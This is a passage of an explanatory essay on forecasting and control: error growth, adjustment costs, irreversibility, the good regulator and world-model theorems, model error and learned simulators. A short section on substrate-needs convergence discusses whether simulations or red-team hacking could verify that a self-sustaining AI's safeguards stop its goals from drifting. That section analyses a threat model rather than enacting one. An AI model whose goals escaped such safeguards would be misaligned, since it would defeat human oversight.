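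They also prove an upper limit on how much reward the program can lose. One part of the limit comes from ignoring later rewards, and it falls as the horizon gets longer. The other part comes from errors in the model. It grows at least as fast as the square of the horizon and shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data. Planning 100 steps ahead instead of 10 therefore multiplies the second part by at least 100, and offsetting that would take at least 10,000 times as much data. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the actual loss may be much smaller.

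### When changing course is costly

A controller that can correct its decisions for free never needs a long forecast. But a government that changes its pension system or a firm that moves its factories has to pay for each correction, and a sudden change usually costs more than a gradual one. These costs seem to be a good reason to want accurate long-range forecasts. Millner and Heyen (2018), in *Prediction*, built a model to find out how strong that reason is.

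In each period a decision-maker chooses a number X, which could be a tax rate or a level of production. The best value for that period is θ, which the decision-maker doesn't know in advance. The loss in the period is

½(X − θ)² + ½α(change in X)²

The number α sets the cost of adjustment. This cost is proportional to the square of each change, so making an adjustment in ten equal steps costs a tenth as much as making it all at once. Early warning saves money because it leaves time for smaller steps.

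At the end of every period, the decision-maker receives a new forecast of every future θ. Each forecast has a separate accuracy for each lead time. Millner and Heyen measure this accuracy by *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. When the decision-maker combines a forecast with earlier beliefs, the precisions add up. For example, if the forecast and the earlier beliefs each have a variance of 4, the combined estimate has a variance of 2. Millner and Heyen also assume that the values of θ in different periods are independent. This isn't very realistic, but it lets them change the accuracy at one lead time without affecting the others.

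The best policy is a weighted average of the old X and the expected values of θ. With α = 3 and a discount of 5 per cent per period, it is roughly

new X = 0.58 × old X + 0.19 × θ now + 0.11 × θ next period + 0.06 × θ the period after + ...

An α of 3 is already high, because someone facing it would follow only about a tenth of the variation in θ. Even at that α, each weight is only 0.55 times the one before, close to the ratio in the doubling system.

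Millner and Heyen first calculate the value of a very small improvement in accuracy at each lead time, ignoring the other lead times. Compared with the same improvement at one step, an improvement at m steps is worth

(β/φ)^(m−1) × (1 − (a²β)^m) / (1 − a²β)

β is the discount factor, a is the weight on the old X, and φ is lower when the decision-maker's own knowledge fades faster with distance into the future. With α = 3, β = 0.95 and φ = 0.9, a small improvement to a forecast ten steps ahead is worth 2.4 times as much as one to a forecast a single step ahead. On this calculation, long forecasts look more valuable because the decision-maker knows so little about the distant future.

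The calculation leaves out the new forecasts that will arrive before the distant future does. To account for them, Millner and Heyen imagine a decision-maker with a fixed total of forecast precision to divide among all lead times. The best division puts most of the precision one to four steps ahead, even when the long run is much more uncertain than the short run. Higher adjustment costs shift some of it to longer lead times, but hardly any goes beyond ten steps, even when these costs are very large.

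Long forecasts do badly because, with the shrinking weights, a warning more than a few steps ahead hardly affects any decision. This is a little surprising, since a forecast made ten steps ahead is still available when the event arrives, and so helps with that event at least as much as an equally accurate forecast made one step ahead. But someone who could forecast only at ten steps would also have to face the next nine with only earlier beliefs. The comparison also favors long forecasts by assuming that precision is equally easy to get at every lead time. Millner and Heyen point out that better measurements are often enough to improve a short forecast, while better long forecasts often require new science.

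Several changes to the model could reverse the result, most obviously allowing only one decision. The American Economic Association's summary of the work, *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), gives the example of farmers, who can't change their crops a couple of months after planting. Farmers need a forecast for the whole season, even if they have an accurate one for next week.

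Millner and Heyen mention two other limits of their model. It assumes that an error of a given size does the same harm in every state of the world, so it leaves out cases where a mistake matters far more in some states than in others. It also assumes that the decision-maker can't affect θ, so they think it suits a town adapting to climate change but not global decisions about how much greenhouse gas to emit. Adjustment in the model can be very expensive, but it is never impossible.

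### Acting late

A controller always needs a forecast that covers the delay before its action takes effect. Suppose each push in the doubling system takes effect d steps after the controller chooses it. The controller can calculate where x would be by then if there were no new disturbances, and choose the push that would bring it back to the target. But by the time the push has worked, d + 1 unforeseen disturbances have built up, just as they do under an open-loop plan. If each is as large as possible, the error is

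(2^(d+1) − 1) × e

| Delay in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error, in multiples of e | 1 | 3 | 7 | 63 | 2,047 |

No controller can guarantee a smaller error unless it can forecast the disturbances. Measuring more often doesn't help, because the disturbances that cause the error arrive after the controller has chosen its action.

Ignoring the delay makes things much worse. Suppose the delay is one step, and the controller pushes by −2 times the previous reading, as if it were current. Starting from 1 with no disturbances, x goes through 2, 2, 0, −4, −8, −8, 0 and 16, and the swings keep growing. A controller that used its model to work out the present state would have brought x to zero and kept it there.

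A delay does more harm when errors grow faster. If they grew by 10 per cent at each step instead of doubling, a delay of five steps would allow an error of about 8e instead of 63e.

A change in interest rates usually takes a year or two to have most of its effect on inflation, so central banks set rates partly by what they expect inflation to be by then. They can correct the rate at their next meeting, but the correction will take just as long to work.

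### Choices that cannot be undone

Some decisions cannot be corrected later. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this irreversibility changes which decision is best, even for someone who cares only about the average result.

Suppose a government is considering a dam that would permanently flood a valley. Compared with leaving the valley alone, the dam would yield a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to yield a benefit of 80, if people need the electricity, or a loss of 70, if cheaper power has made the dam useless and people miss the valley. The government will know which is true before the second period starts.

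| | If the dam proves useful | If it proves a mistake | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 90 | −60 | 15 |
| Wait, then decide | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| Decide now with perfect foresight | 90 | 0 | 45 |

A planner who used only the mean second-period gain of 5 would build the dam at once, valuing building now at 15 and waiting at 5. Waiting is worth 40, because a government that waits can avoid a 50% chance of losing 70. Economists call this extra 35 the *option value* of waiting (or quasi-option value, to distinguish it from related ideas). Certainty equivalence fails here because building the dam can't be undone, whereas a government that waits can still build later.

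In the table, perfect foresight raises the average by 30, from 15 to 45, for a government that has to decide now or never, but by only 5 for one that can wait. Waiting therefore provides most of the benefit of perfect foresight, as long as the government learns something in the meantime.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. If the government could remove the dam and restore the valley at a cost of c, building now would gain an average of 50 − c/2, which is better than waiting only if c is below 20. If c is above 20, waiting is better, just as it is when the dam cannot be removed.

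Waiting is not always the cautious choice. If the dam gained 40 in the first period instead of 10, building it immediately would average 45 and waiting would be a mistake. Doing nothing can also be irreversible. A government that delays cutting carbon dioxide emissions keeps its money, but much of the extra gas will stay in the air for centuries.

### Keeping later corrections cheap

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

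Chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants around 1930 because they were much safer than the toxic or flammable gases then in use. In 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. By then, manufacturers were using them in refrigerators and spray cans worldwide. Governments agreed to restrict them in 1987, but the gases last so long that scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover until the 2060s. Feedback seems to have worked here, although nobody foresaw the problem at the start. It might not have worked if the damage had grown several times faster.

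Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that would be easy to correct and watching for signs that they needed correcting, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. Policy analysts have since developed this idea for *deep uncertainty*, in which experts can't agree on the probabilities or even on the right model. In 2001 Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave proposed policies that specify in advance what officials should monitor and which readings should trigger a change. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues later added maps of possible sequences of actions, which show how long each action would work and which others would still be possible afterwards.

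A town can decide the height of a sea wall in stages. It can build a low wall on foundations wide enough for a higher one, then raise it only if necessary. Suppose raising the wall takes ten years and the sea rises by at most 1.5 centimetres a year. The town can then wait to start work until the sea is 15 centimetres below the highest level that the wall can safely handle. It needs a reliable upper limit on how much the sea can rise in the next ten years, but not a forecast for the end of the century.

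The Environment Agency's plan for the Thames estuary works in a similar way. The agency expects the present Thames Barrier to protect London until about 2070 and plans to decide around 2040 what should replace it. Officials monitor sea level and other conditions and can bring the decision forward if the sea rises faster than expected.

The wide foundations are a waste of money if the sea hardly rises, and someone has to monitor the sea level for decades. This approach also fails if the sea rises faster than the town can respond. If an ice sheet could collapse quickly enough to raise the sea by half a metre within ten years, a trigger at 15 centimetres would be far too late.

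### Judging a particular case

How far ahead a controller has to predict depends on how fast errors grow, how long an action takes to work, and how hard it is to change course or undo the action. The delay before an action works sets the minimum length of the forecast, and the forecast has to be longer when corrections are difficult or impossible. The growth rate of errors mostly determines whether anyone can make a forecast that long, and the controller is in serious trouble only if no one can.

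Evacuating a large coastal city before a hurricane takes two or three days, and forecasters now predict a storm's track with useful accuracy about five days ahead, so officials generally have enough warning to decide. They sometimes evacuate a city that the storm then misses, but the residents can go home.

A large dam is a harder case because it may take ten years to build and then stand for a century, and removing it is expensive. Lunsford and West's simple models gave reasonable ranges for average economic growth over 25 years but not over 50, so a planner has little idea how much electricity people will want for most of the dam's life. Building several smaller dams, one at a time, would make each decision easier to correct, though it might cost more in total.

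The same four quantities matter in the dispute over substrate-needs convergence, but nobody has measured any of them for a self-sustaining AI.

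## How much of the world a controller's model must contain

A controller that looks only a few steps ahead might still need a very detailed model of those steps. People have long disagreed about how much detail it needs, and whether it needs a model at all. Conant and Ashby (1970) stated their conclusion in their title, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued instead that robots could act intelligently without a model, because the world is its own best model and a robot can look at it.

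### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby consider a system, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. Each event in the system has a fixed probability. They call a regulator successful if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome, which roughly means that the outcome varies as little as possible.

Suppose the weather outside a greenhouse is cold, mild or hot, and the regulator can heat, do nothing or cool. If it heats on cold days, does nothing on mild days and cools on hot days, the greenhouse always stays at 20 degrees, so the entropy of its temperature is zero.

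The proof relies on the fact that if a regulator's different responses to the same event lead to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the outcome that is more common overall. For example, if the greenhouse is at 20 degrees on 70 per cent of days and 25 degrees on the rest, the entropy is 0.88 bits. Changing a tenth of all days from 25 degrees to 20 lowers it to 0.72. So under an optimal regulator, each event leads to only one outcome. Several actions may produce that outcome, but the simplest optimal regulator always uses the same one. It therefore has a fixed rule that gives one action for each event, and Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

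This definition of a model is much weaker than what most people mean by the word. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that only copied its input would qualify. A regulator that always did the same thing would also qualify. If the greenhouse were in a deep cave that stayed at 12 degrees all year, the simplest optimal regulator would do nothing, yet it would count as a model of the weather outside.

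The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state exactly, although *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends it to regulators with imperfect knowledge. Low entropy may also be undesirable. One commenter on Wentworth's essay imagined a city whose streets fill with garbage unless someone tries to stop it, and trying may not work. A regulator that did nothing would count as good because the outcome would be perfectly predictable. Another commenter replied that "good" here only means good at keeping the outcome regular, which is how Conant and Ashby define it. They also admit that some equally successful regulators are not models, but say that these are all needlessly complex.

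The slogan is still influential. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that effective regulation requires a model and says that even a thermostat has one. But if a thermostat that only compares the temperature with two numbers has a model, the theorem gives an engineer very little guidance on what to build. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the definition applies even to systems that do not use an internal model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, show that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having a model, but they allow the model to be trivial and treat it as part of how the observer chooses to view the system.

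### Cancelling a disturbance exactly

Conant and Ashby thought a regulator that only reacts to errors could never be perfect, because an error has to occur before the regulator can respond. In the doubling system, for example, the feedback rule u = −2x always leaves an error as large as the latest disturbance. But if the disturbances follow a pattern, a controller can learn to cancel them after the first few errors.

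Suppose a steady push of 0.1 acts at every step. A controller that also keeps a running total of its past errors can use

u = −3x − (total of earlier errors)

x starts on target, goes to 0.1, then returns to zero and stays there. The running total settles at 0.1, the size of the push, although the controller was never given that value. If the true growth factor is 2.1 instead of 2, the error still shrinks to zero, because the total keeps changing until the error is zero.

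If the push alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, the controller instead needs a memory that changes sign at every step before it adds the latest error. The table shows the size of the error that remains after the first two steps.

| Controller | Steady push | Alternating push |
|---|---|---|
| No memory (u = −2x) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Memory that keeps its sign | 0 | 0.2 |
| Memory that changes sign | 0.2 | 0 |

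In 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a general version of this for linear systems, called the *internal model principle*. If a feedback controller can cancel every disturbance of some class exactly, and can still do so when the system differs slightly from its design, then the controller must contain something that could generate disturbances of that class. A memory that holds its value can generate any steady push. To cancel a regular wave, the controller needs an oscillator of the same frequency, but it can get the wave's height and timing from its errors.

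Thobani's objection applies to this principle as well, since a single stored number is hardly a model of the world. But under the principle, that number must capture the pattern of the pushes. The controller doesn't need to know whether they come from wind, a badly levelled floor or something else. As the table shows, a controller with the wrong pattern does worse than one with no memory.

A chaotic disturbance can still follow a simple rule. Suppose the pushes follow the logistic map at r = 4, rescaled to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Francis and Wonham's theorem doesn't cover this case, but a controller with the rule in its model can work out the last push from its measurements and calculate the next one. An error in its estimate grows at most fourfold in one step, so with good measurements the controller can cancel nearly all of the disturbance. It couldn't predict the push fifty steps ahead,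 but it only needs to predict the next one.

### Agents that can do many things

A controller with one task often needs very little information about the world. Wentworth repaired the good regulator theorem by considering a controller that has to prepare before it receives its task.

Suppose someone sees the result of a die roll and will later bet on it, but wants to remember as little as possible. If the bet will be on whether the number is odd or even, one bit is enough. If the bet could be on any of the six numbers, the person has to remember the exact result. Wentworth proves in general that if every difference in what the controller knows about the system could matter for some later task, the smallest sufficient memory is equivalent to a full probability distribution over the system's states.

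Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about agents that can achieve many goals. The world in their proof has finitely many states, and the agent always knows the current one. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can eventually reach any state from any other. A goal is a sequence of things to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. The number of things in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*, n.

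Richens and colleagues consider an agent that doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, if the best possible agent would succeed with probability q, this one must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ)q, where δ is called the failure rate. They prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out approximately how its world behaves.

Suppose a robot lives in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70 per cent of pushes. We want to work out this number from the robot's choices alone. We ask it to push the door ten times, and its first action must commit it to one of two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times.

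1. With r = 6, "at most 6" would succeed 35 per cent of the time, so a perfect robot chooses "more than 6".
2. With r = 7, "at most 7" would succeed 62 per cent of the time, so the robot switches.
3. A switch at 7 tells us that the door opens on between about 65 and 74 per cent of pushes.

With more pushes the range gets narrower, and we can repeat the test for every state, action and result. If P is the true probability of a result, the error in our estimate is at most

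√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the door, a robot with a failure rate of 10 per cent on goals up to depth 101 gives an estimate within 0.07 of the true value. At depth 10,001, the estimate is within 0.007. Even a robot with a failure rate of 90 per cent would give an estimate within about 0.02 at that depth.

The bound is much less informative about rare events. If a result has a probability of one in a thousand, the error at depth 101 and a failure rate of 10 per cent can be nearly five times that probability. The robot could therefore be very capable by this standard without having learned that the door occasionally comes off its hinges.

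Agents that look only one step ahead are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally, without revealing anything about the probabilities, for all goals that it must achieve with its next action. It only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so it would make the same choice whether the best two actions succeeded 90 and 20 per cent of the time or 51 and 50 per cent.

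An experiment also tested a simplified method on a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more data could handle deeper goals, and the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The error fell even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that an agent's choices contain information about the world, but not that the agent uses that information to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem too. The theorem also assumes that the agent can always return to any earlier state, so it doesn't cover irreversible choices such as building a dam.

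A deeper worry is that the goals used in the proof amount to bets about probabilities. Unsurprisingly, an agent that bets well on how often a door opens must know how often it opens. Ordinary goals sometimes include such bets. In one of the paper's examples, a robot must decide whether to repair a machine or fetch an engineer, and the better choice depends on how likely each is to succeed. But few jobs would involve bets on every possible result of every action.

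Two extensions from 2026 make it clearer how much the required model depends on the choice of goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves similar results for agents that do well on average, rather than on every goal, and can't observe the whole state. These agents need memory. If two corridors look identical but the exit is on the left in one and on the right in the other, a robot that often has to leave each of them must remember which one it entered.

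Nayebi also shows that ordinary yes-or-no bets reveal only whether an event is more likely than not. To recover the probability itself, someone has to offer the agent the same bet at many different odds. Similarly, the beetle farmer needed to know only whether the chance of damage was above 0.1, but someone advising farmers with many different costs needs to know the actual chance.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows the agent to choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every either-or choice and reveal nothing. The paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. Suppose a robot prefers three failures in a row to a single success, but a single success to four failures in a row. If it chooses optimally, the chance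 of success must be between about 28 and 32 per cent.

Cifuentes's result holds even if the agent can't observe anything. The goals refer to the hidden states, so the agent still has to know the probabilities to choose the better bet. It can then achieve the goal by moving at random for as long as necessary, without ever knowing that it has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if the agent were penalized for taking too long. If the goals referred only to what the agent could observe, it would not need to know about the hidden world.

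### Models made for one purpose

If a controller has only one purpose, its model can leave out a great deal. Grimm and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, make this precise using the *Bellman update*, a standard step in calculating how good a state is:

value of a state = expected reward + γ × expected value of the next state

Here γ is the discount factor. The expectations depend on the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same result for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

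Suppose a pinball that enters the bumpers can leave by a thousand routes, worth 5,000 points on average. A model in which the ball always leaves by a single route worth 5,000 points gives the same update as a perfect simulation of the bumpers. But if a new rule gave points only for leaving on the left, the one-route model would be useless.

Requiring a model to give correct updates for more value functions leaves fewer acceptable models. If a value function is 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, its update depends directly on the probability of reaching that state. A model that gives correct updates for every function of this kind must therefore have every probability right. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) requires only that the model give the correct long-run value of each policy for the actual rewards, which can leave many simpler models acceptable even if the requirement covers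 all policies.

The best-known example is MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019. Without being given the rules, it learned to play 57 Atari games, as well as Go, chess and shogi, where it roughly matched AlphaZero. Its tree search uses a learned model that predicts only the reward, how good the position is, and which moves the program is likely to choose. The model doesn't have to reproduce the board or the screen. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence explains why this works.

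In 2023 Jinke He and colleagues reported that MuZero's learned model could not reliably evaluate policies unlike those it had trained on, which limited how much planning could improve MuZero's play. The original model also predicted only one next state for each move, so it could not represent different results of a dice roll. In 2022 Ioannis Antonoglou and colleagues added chance events to the model, and the new version played backgammon and the puzzle game 2048 better than the original.

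### Two buttons

Branwen's example, in which one button leads to chaos and another gives the largest possible reward, shows how little a controller's model sometimes has to contain. Suppose a population follows the logistic map at r = 4 whatever the player does. At each step, the chaotic button gives a reward equal to the population's next value, which is between 0 and 1, and the safe button gives a fixed reward.

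| Safe button pays | Can the player see the population? | What the player must know about the chaos | Best average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | It never pays more than 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | No | It pays 0.5 on average | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | Yes | The rule for the next step | 0.71 |

In the first game, Branwen's, the player needs no model of the chaos. In the second, one number is enough. In the third, the player calculates the next value and presses the chaotic button whenever that value will be above 0.6, which happens on about 44 per cent of steps. Even in this game, forecasting more than one step ahead would not help, because neither button changes the population.

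Now suppose the player works for many employers, and each pays for the population to fall in a different range. The player will need to know the chance of every range, which takes a nearly complete model of the next step. So value equivalence and Richens and colleagues' theorem don't contradict each other. An agent can ignore whatever doesn't affect its goals, but that leaves very little to ignore if it must be ready for almost any goal.

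Neither result requires accurate long-range forecasts. Richens and colleagues recover only the probabilities for the next step. If we divided the logistic map's range into 100 equal intervals, an agent could know how often each interval led to each of the others. Given only the present interval, it would lose track of the population after about seven steps, but it could still estimate the long-run frequencies well.

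Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent for the real world is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. If so, the world's size and variety are probably a greater obstacle than chaos, since the rule for a chaotic system's next step can fit on one line. The agent may not need the finest details. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says that a model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose, and some weather models seem to forecast better because they leave out individual storms. But nobody has shown how many details an agent can still ignore as it takes on more purposes.

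### Measuring the necessary detail

Richens and colleagues' experiment varied the depth of the goals, but its world had only 20 states and no fine detail for a model to leave out. A better test would use a system with slow and fast parts, such as Lorenz 96.

Researchers could train models that include none, some or all of the fast variables, and give each one to the same planner with the same computing power. The planner would push the slow variables to achieve a single goal, such as keeping one of them below a certain level. The researchers would then test the planner on ten goals, a thousand goals, and goals with more steps. For each set of goals, they would look for the simplest model that let the planner do nearly as well as it could with a perfect simulator.

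If the detail a model needs soon stopped increasing as the researchers added goals, that would suggest even a general agent could ignore most of the chaos. If it kept increasing, a general agent would need to model much more of the chaos. The researchers could also train agents without an explicit model and use Richens and colleagues' method to test whether those agents had learned anything about the fast variables.

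The result would depend heavily on the goals. A thousand goals about the slow variables might require no more detail than ten, while one goal about a fast variable could require modeling that variable. The researchers should therefore choose the goals before training the models, and base them on what people would want such a controller to do.

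## When simulated futures mislead

In the exchange under Petillo's post on substrate-needs convergence, the critic suggested that an AI could run 10,000 simulations of 100,000 years each to check that its safeguards would keep its goals from changing. The critic thought it would be a positive sign if no simulated future came close to a breach.

Suppose the safeguards fail in a share p of all the futures that the model can produce. The chance that 10,000 independent runs contain no failure is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.0003. A clean result therefore gives an upper bound on p of about 3 in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence. The critic's AI only has to stay safe for twenty years before it destroys itself. If failures are equally likely at any time, the upper bound for those twenty years is about 6 in 100 million.

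These bounds apply only to failures the model can represent. Suppose the AI starts with the beliefs in the first column below and then gets 10,000 clean runs.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards work | 50% | 83% |
| They have a flaw that shows up in one run in 100 | 40% | 0% |
| They have a flaw that the model can't represent | 10% | 17% |

The critic is right that the result is good news, but the first 1,000 runs provide nearly all of the benefit, and a million more would leave the 17 per cent unchanged.

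The theory's defender replied with the old joke that theory and practice are the same in theory but often not in practice. He claimed that an AI would interact with the living world in important ways that no amount of computing could predict, and that this followed from logic. He also said that nobody has tried such an arrangement, so there will be no experience to learn from until it is too late.

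His last point is good. The 10 per cent in the table is a guess about how often models of this kind leave out something fatal, and nobody has a record of such models to base it on. His appeal to logic is weaker, because every model leaves things out but the missing parts aren't necessarily fatal. The critic answered that people face unknown interactions with or without an AI, and that the same worry would have stopped early research on electricity.

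The critic also suggested having the best human hackers attack copies of parts of the security system. This would be better evidence than more simulations, because a hacker working on a real component can find a flaw that the model's designers never thought of.

### A slightly wrong rule

A model can mislead without leaving out anything as dramatic as a new kind of disaster. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, imagine a student with unlimited computing power who uses the logistic map at r = 4 to forecast the number of fish in a pond. The true rule is slightly different:

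x(t+1) = 0.9 × 4x(t)(1 − x(t)) + 0.1 × 3.2x(t)(1 − 2x(t)² + x(t)³)

The added curve has nearly the same shape as the logistic curve, so a one-step forecast is off by at most 0.005.

Suppose the beetles in the earlier example follow this rule, while the farmer still uses the logistic map. The survey puts the population between 0.3000 and 0.3001, and the farmer runs the map forward from many values in that range.

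| Year | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's rollouts | 0.022 | 0.45 to 0.48 | 0.04 to 0.17 |
| True rule, same starting range | 0.025 | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.74 to 0.90 |

In year 11 there are more than four times as many beetles as in any of the rollouts. The farmer has no warning of this, because the rollouts agree fairly well with each other. Their spread reflects uncertainty about the starting state but not about the rule. Rollouts that use the right rule also become uninformative eventually, but as Frigg and colleagues put it, "becoming uninformative and being misleading are very different vices".

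They tested this by running 1,024 rollouts under each rule from the same starting values. The two sets overlapped well after four steps but hardly at all after eight. They repeated the comparison for 2,048 randomly chosen starting distributions. After eight steps, the student's probabilities agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter of cases and were seriously misleading in almost half.

The student then opens a casino. He divides the range from 0 to 1 into 32 bins and takes bets on which bin will contain the population four steps later, when his forecasts still look good. If his model gives a bin a 1 per cent chance, he pays a winner 100 times the stake. If the population lands there 5 per cent of the time, a gambler who bets on that bin gets back an average of five pounds for every pound staked.

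Nine gamblers each started with £1,000 and knew nothing that the casino didn't. In every round, one staked a tenth of his money on bins with a probability above one half, the next did the same on bins between one quarter and one half, and so on. After 2,500 rounds, seven had at least £10,000 and the other two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and repeated the game for each of the 2,048 starting distributions. Most casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, and all had done so by about the fortieth.

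One remedy is to set a minimum probability and never offer odds based on anything lower. With a minimum of 0.05, two gamblers still made money. With 0.1 one did, and with 0.2 none did. But a high minimum can also make the rollouts useless. Nets are worth buying whenever the chance of damage is above 0.1, so a farmer who never put that chance below 0.2 would be safe but would buy nets every year, regardless of the rollouts.

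Another remedy is to average the forecasts of many models, giving more weight to the more plausible ones. Frigg and colleagues object that nobody can list every possible model or say how much weight each deserves, and that the true rule may not be on anyone's list. That seems too pessimistic in practice, since an average can be useful without including a perfect model, but their objection does mean that averaging carries no guarantee.

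The student's forecasts for the pond recover by step 32, when both sets of rollouts have spread out and look much like the long-run frequencies of the logistic map. Other small errors leave forecasts wrong however long he waits. If a population follows the logistic map at r = 3.82, it varies irregularly and is often between 0.6 and 0.9. At r = 3.83 it settles into a three-year cycle of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96, and never falls in that range again.

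### How often small model errors ruin a forecast

To generalize beyond the pond, Frigg and colleagues rely on *structural stability*. A system is structurally stable, roughly, if a small change in its equations changes its paths only a little. Mathematicians have shown that many systems with more than two dimensions are not structurally stable, so Frigg and colleagues argue that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should first show that the model is. They admit that they have no rigorous proof that probabilities drift apart whenever a system lacks this stability.

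Their main practical target was UKCP09, a set of British climate projections that gave probabilities for details such as the temperature on London's hottest day in 2080. They say their argument does not cast doubt on global warming itself, which is supported by evidence from basic physics and observations.

Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, reply that this is an argument by analogy, and that many climate models differ from the pond in ways that weaken it. They consider most of the claims overstated. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), accept that errors in a model's structure sometimes ruin a forecast faster than ordinary chaos does, but question how common this is. They argue that a model can lack structural stability without making large errors, so researchers have to judge each model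 separately. Their title refers to the "hawkmoth effect", a name for the damage done by small model errors, though according to *Climate modelling and structural stability* people sometimes use the term a bit loosely.

A frictionless pendulum illustrates the critics' point. It swings forever, whereas a pendulum with the slightest friction eventually stops, so the frictionless equation is not structurally stable. Yet the equation predicts the next few swings of a low-friction pendulum very well. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that the criticisms fail. They repeat that model error sets a limit in principle on useful probability forecasts when a model's dynamics are structurally unstable.

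The critics seem right that structural stability is a poor guide to whether a particular forecast will mislead. Comparing the model error with the uncertainty in the starting state is more useful. In a system that doubles errors, both grow at the same rate, so the rollouts are likely to miss the truth only if the error the model adds at each step is larger than the starting uncertainty.

The farmer's survey was accurate to 0.0001, but the rule was wrong by up to 0.005. If the survey had put the population between 0.29 and 0.31, the rollouts would have spread much more widely and included the true population. Because the model can be wrong too, weather forecasters vary it as well as the starting state. They can check against each day's weather whether they have varied the model enough, but nobody can yet check a forecast for 2080 this way.

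### Long runs of a learned simulator

A learned simulator usually predicts one step ahead, then uses that prediction as the input for the next step. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues point out that small differences between such a model and the real system eventually make its predictions essentially random, even if the real system repeats a regular cycle. For example, if a model of a flashing light makes each cycle 1 per cent too long, after fifty cycles it predicts darkness when the light is on. In a chaotic system, the predictions go wrong much sooner.

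For systems that involve chance, the *simulation lemma* limits how much harm these errors can do. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh published an early version around 2000. Suppose that for every state and action, the model's probability for any set of next states is within ε of the true one. Suppose also that a plan lasts H steps and earns between 0 and 1 point at each step. We can then match each simulated step with a real one so that they differ with probability at most ε. After t steps, the chance that the rollout has left the real course is at most t × ε, and each later step can be wrong by at most one point. Adding these up gives

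error in the predicted total ≤ ε × H(H − 1)/2

With ε = 0.01, a ten-step plan can earn up to 10 points, and the model's prediction is off by at most 0.45 points. A hundred-step plan can earn up to 100 points, but the prediction could be off by as much as 49.5, which makes it nearly useless as a guarantee.

The lemma has two important limitations. It requires the model to be accurate in every state, but a learned model may be much worse in states that its training data didn't include, and a rollout that has gone wrong is likely to reach such states. The lemma is also uninformative about the farmer's model, which predicts a single, slightly wrong number each year and so gives the true outcome a probability of zero, making ε equal to 1.

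Michael Janner and colleagues proposed a practical way around this in 2019. Their program recorded states that a simulated robot had actually reached, and started many short rollouts from them instead of a few long ones from the beginning. With ε = 0.01, a ten-step rollout that starts from a real state has at most a 10 per cent chance of going off course. On one task with a four-legged robot, the program learned about as much from 300,000 real steps as a leading method without a model learned from 3 million. But a short rollout can't show what happens after it ends, so the program needs a separate estimate of future rewards.

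Recent models vary widely in how long they can run before they go wrong. In August 2025 Google DeepMind said that Genie 3, which generates a world that a person can explore, stayed consistent for a few minutes. LeWorldModel, from 2026, plans only a short way ahead before it needs a new image. Learned climate models can run for much longer. In 2023 the Allen Institute for AI reported one that remained stable for 100 simulated years. Its weather stayed realistic on average, but nobody could use it to forecast a particular day decades ahead.

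Shorter time steps can also make a simulator less realistic. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that Pangu-Weather's 1-hour network eventually produced fine detail that its training data barely contained.

### Why the best simulated plan disappoints

Suppose a planner simulates 100 plans that are all equally good, and each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the plan with the highest score will look about 2.5 points better than it is. The gap grows to about 3.2 points with 1,000 plans and about 4.9 with a million. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

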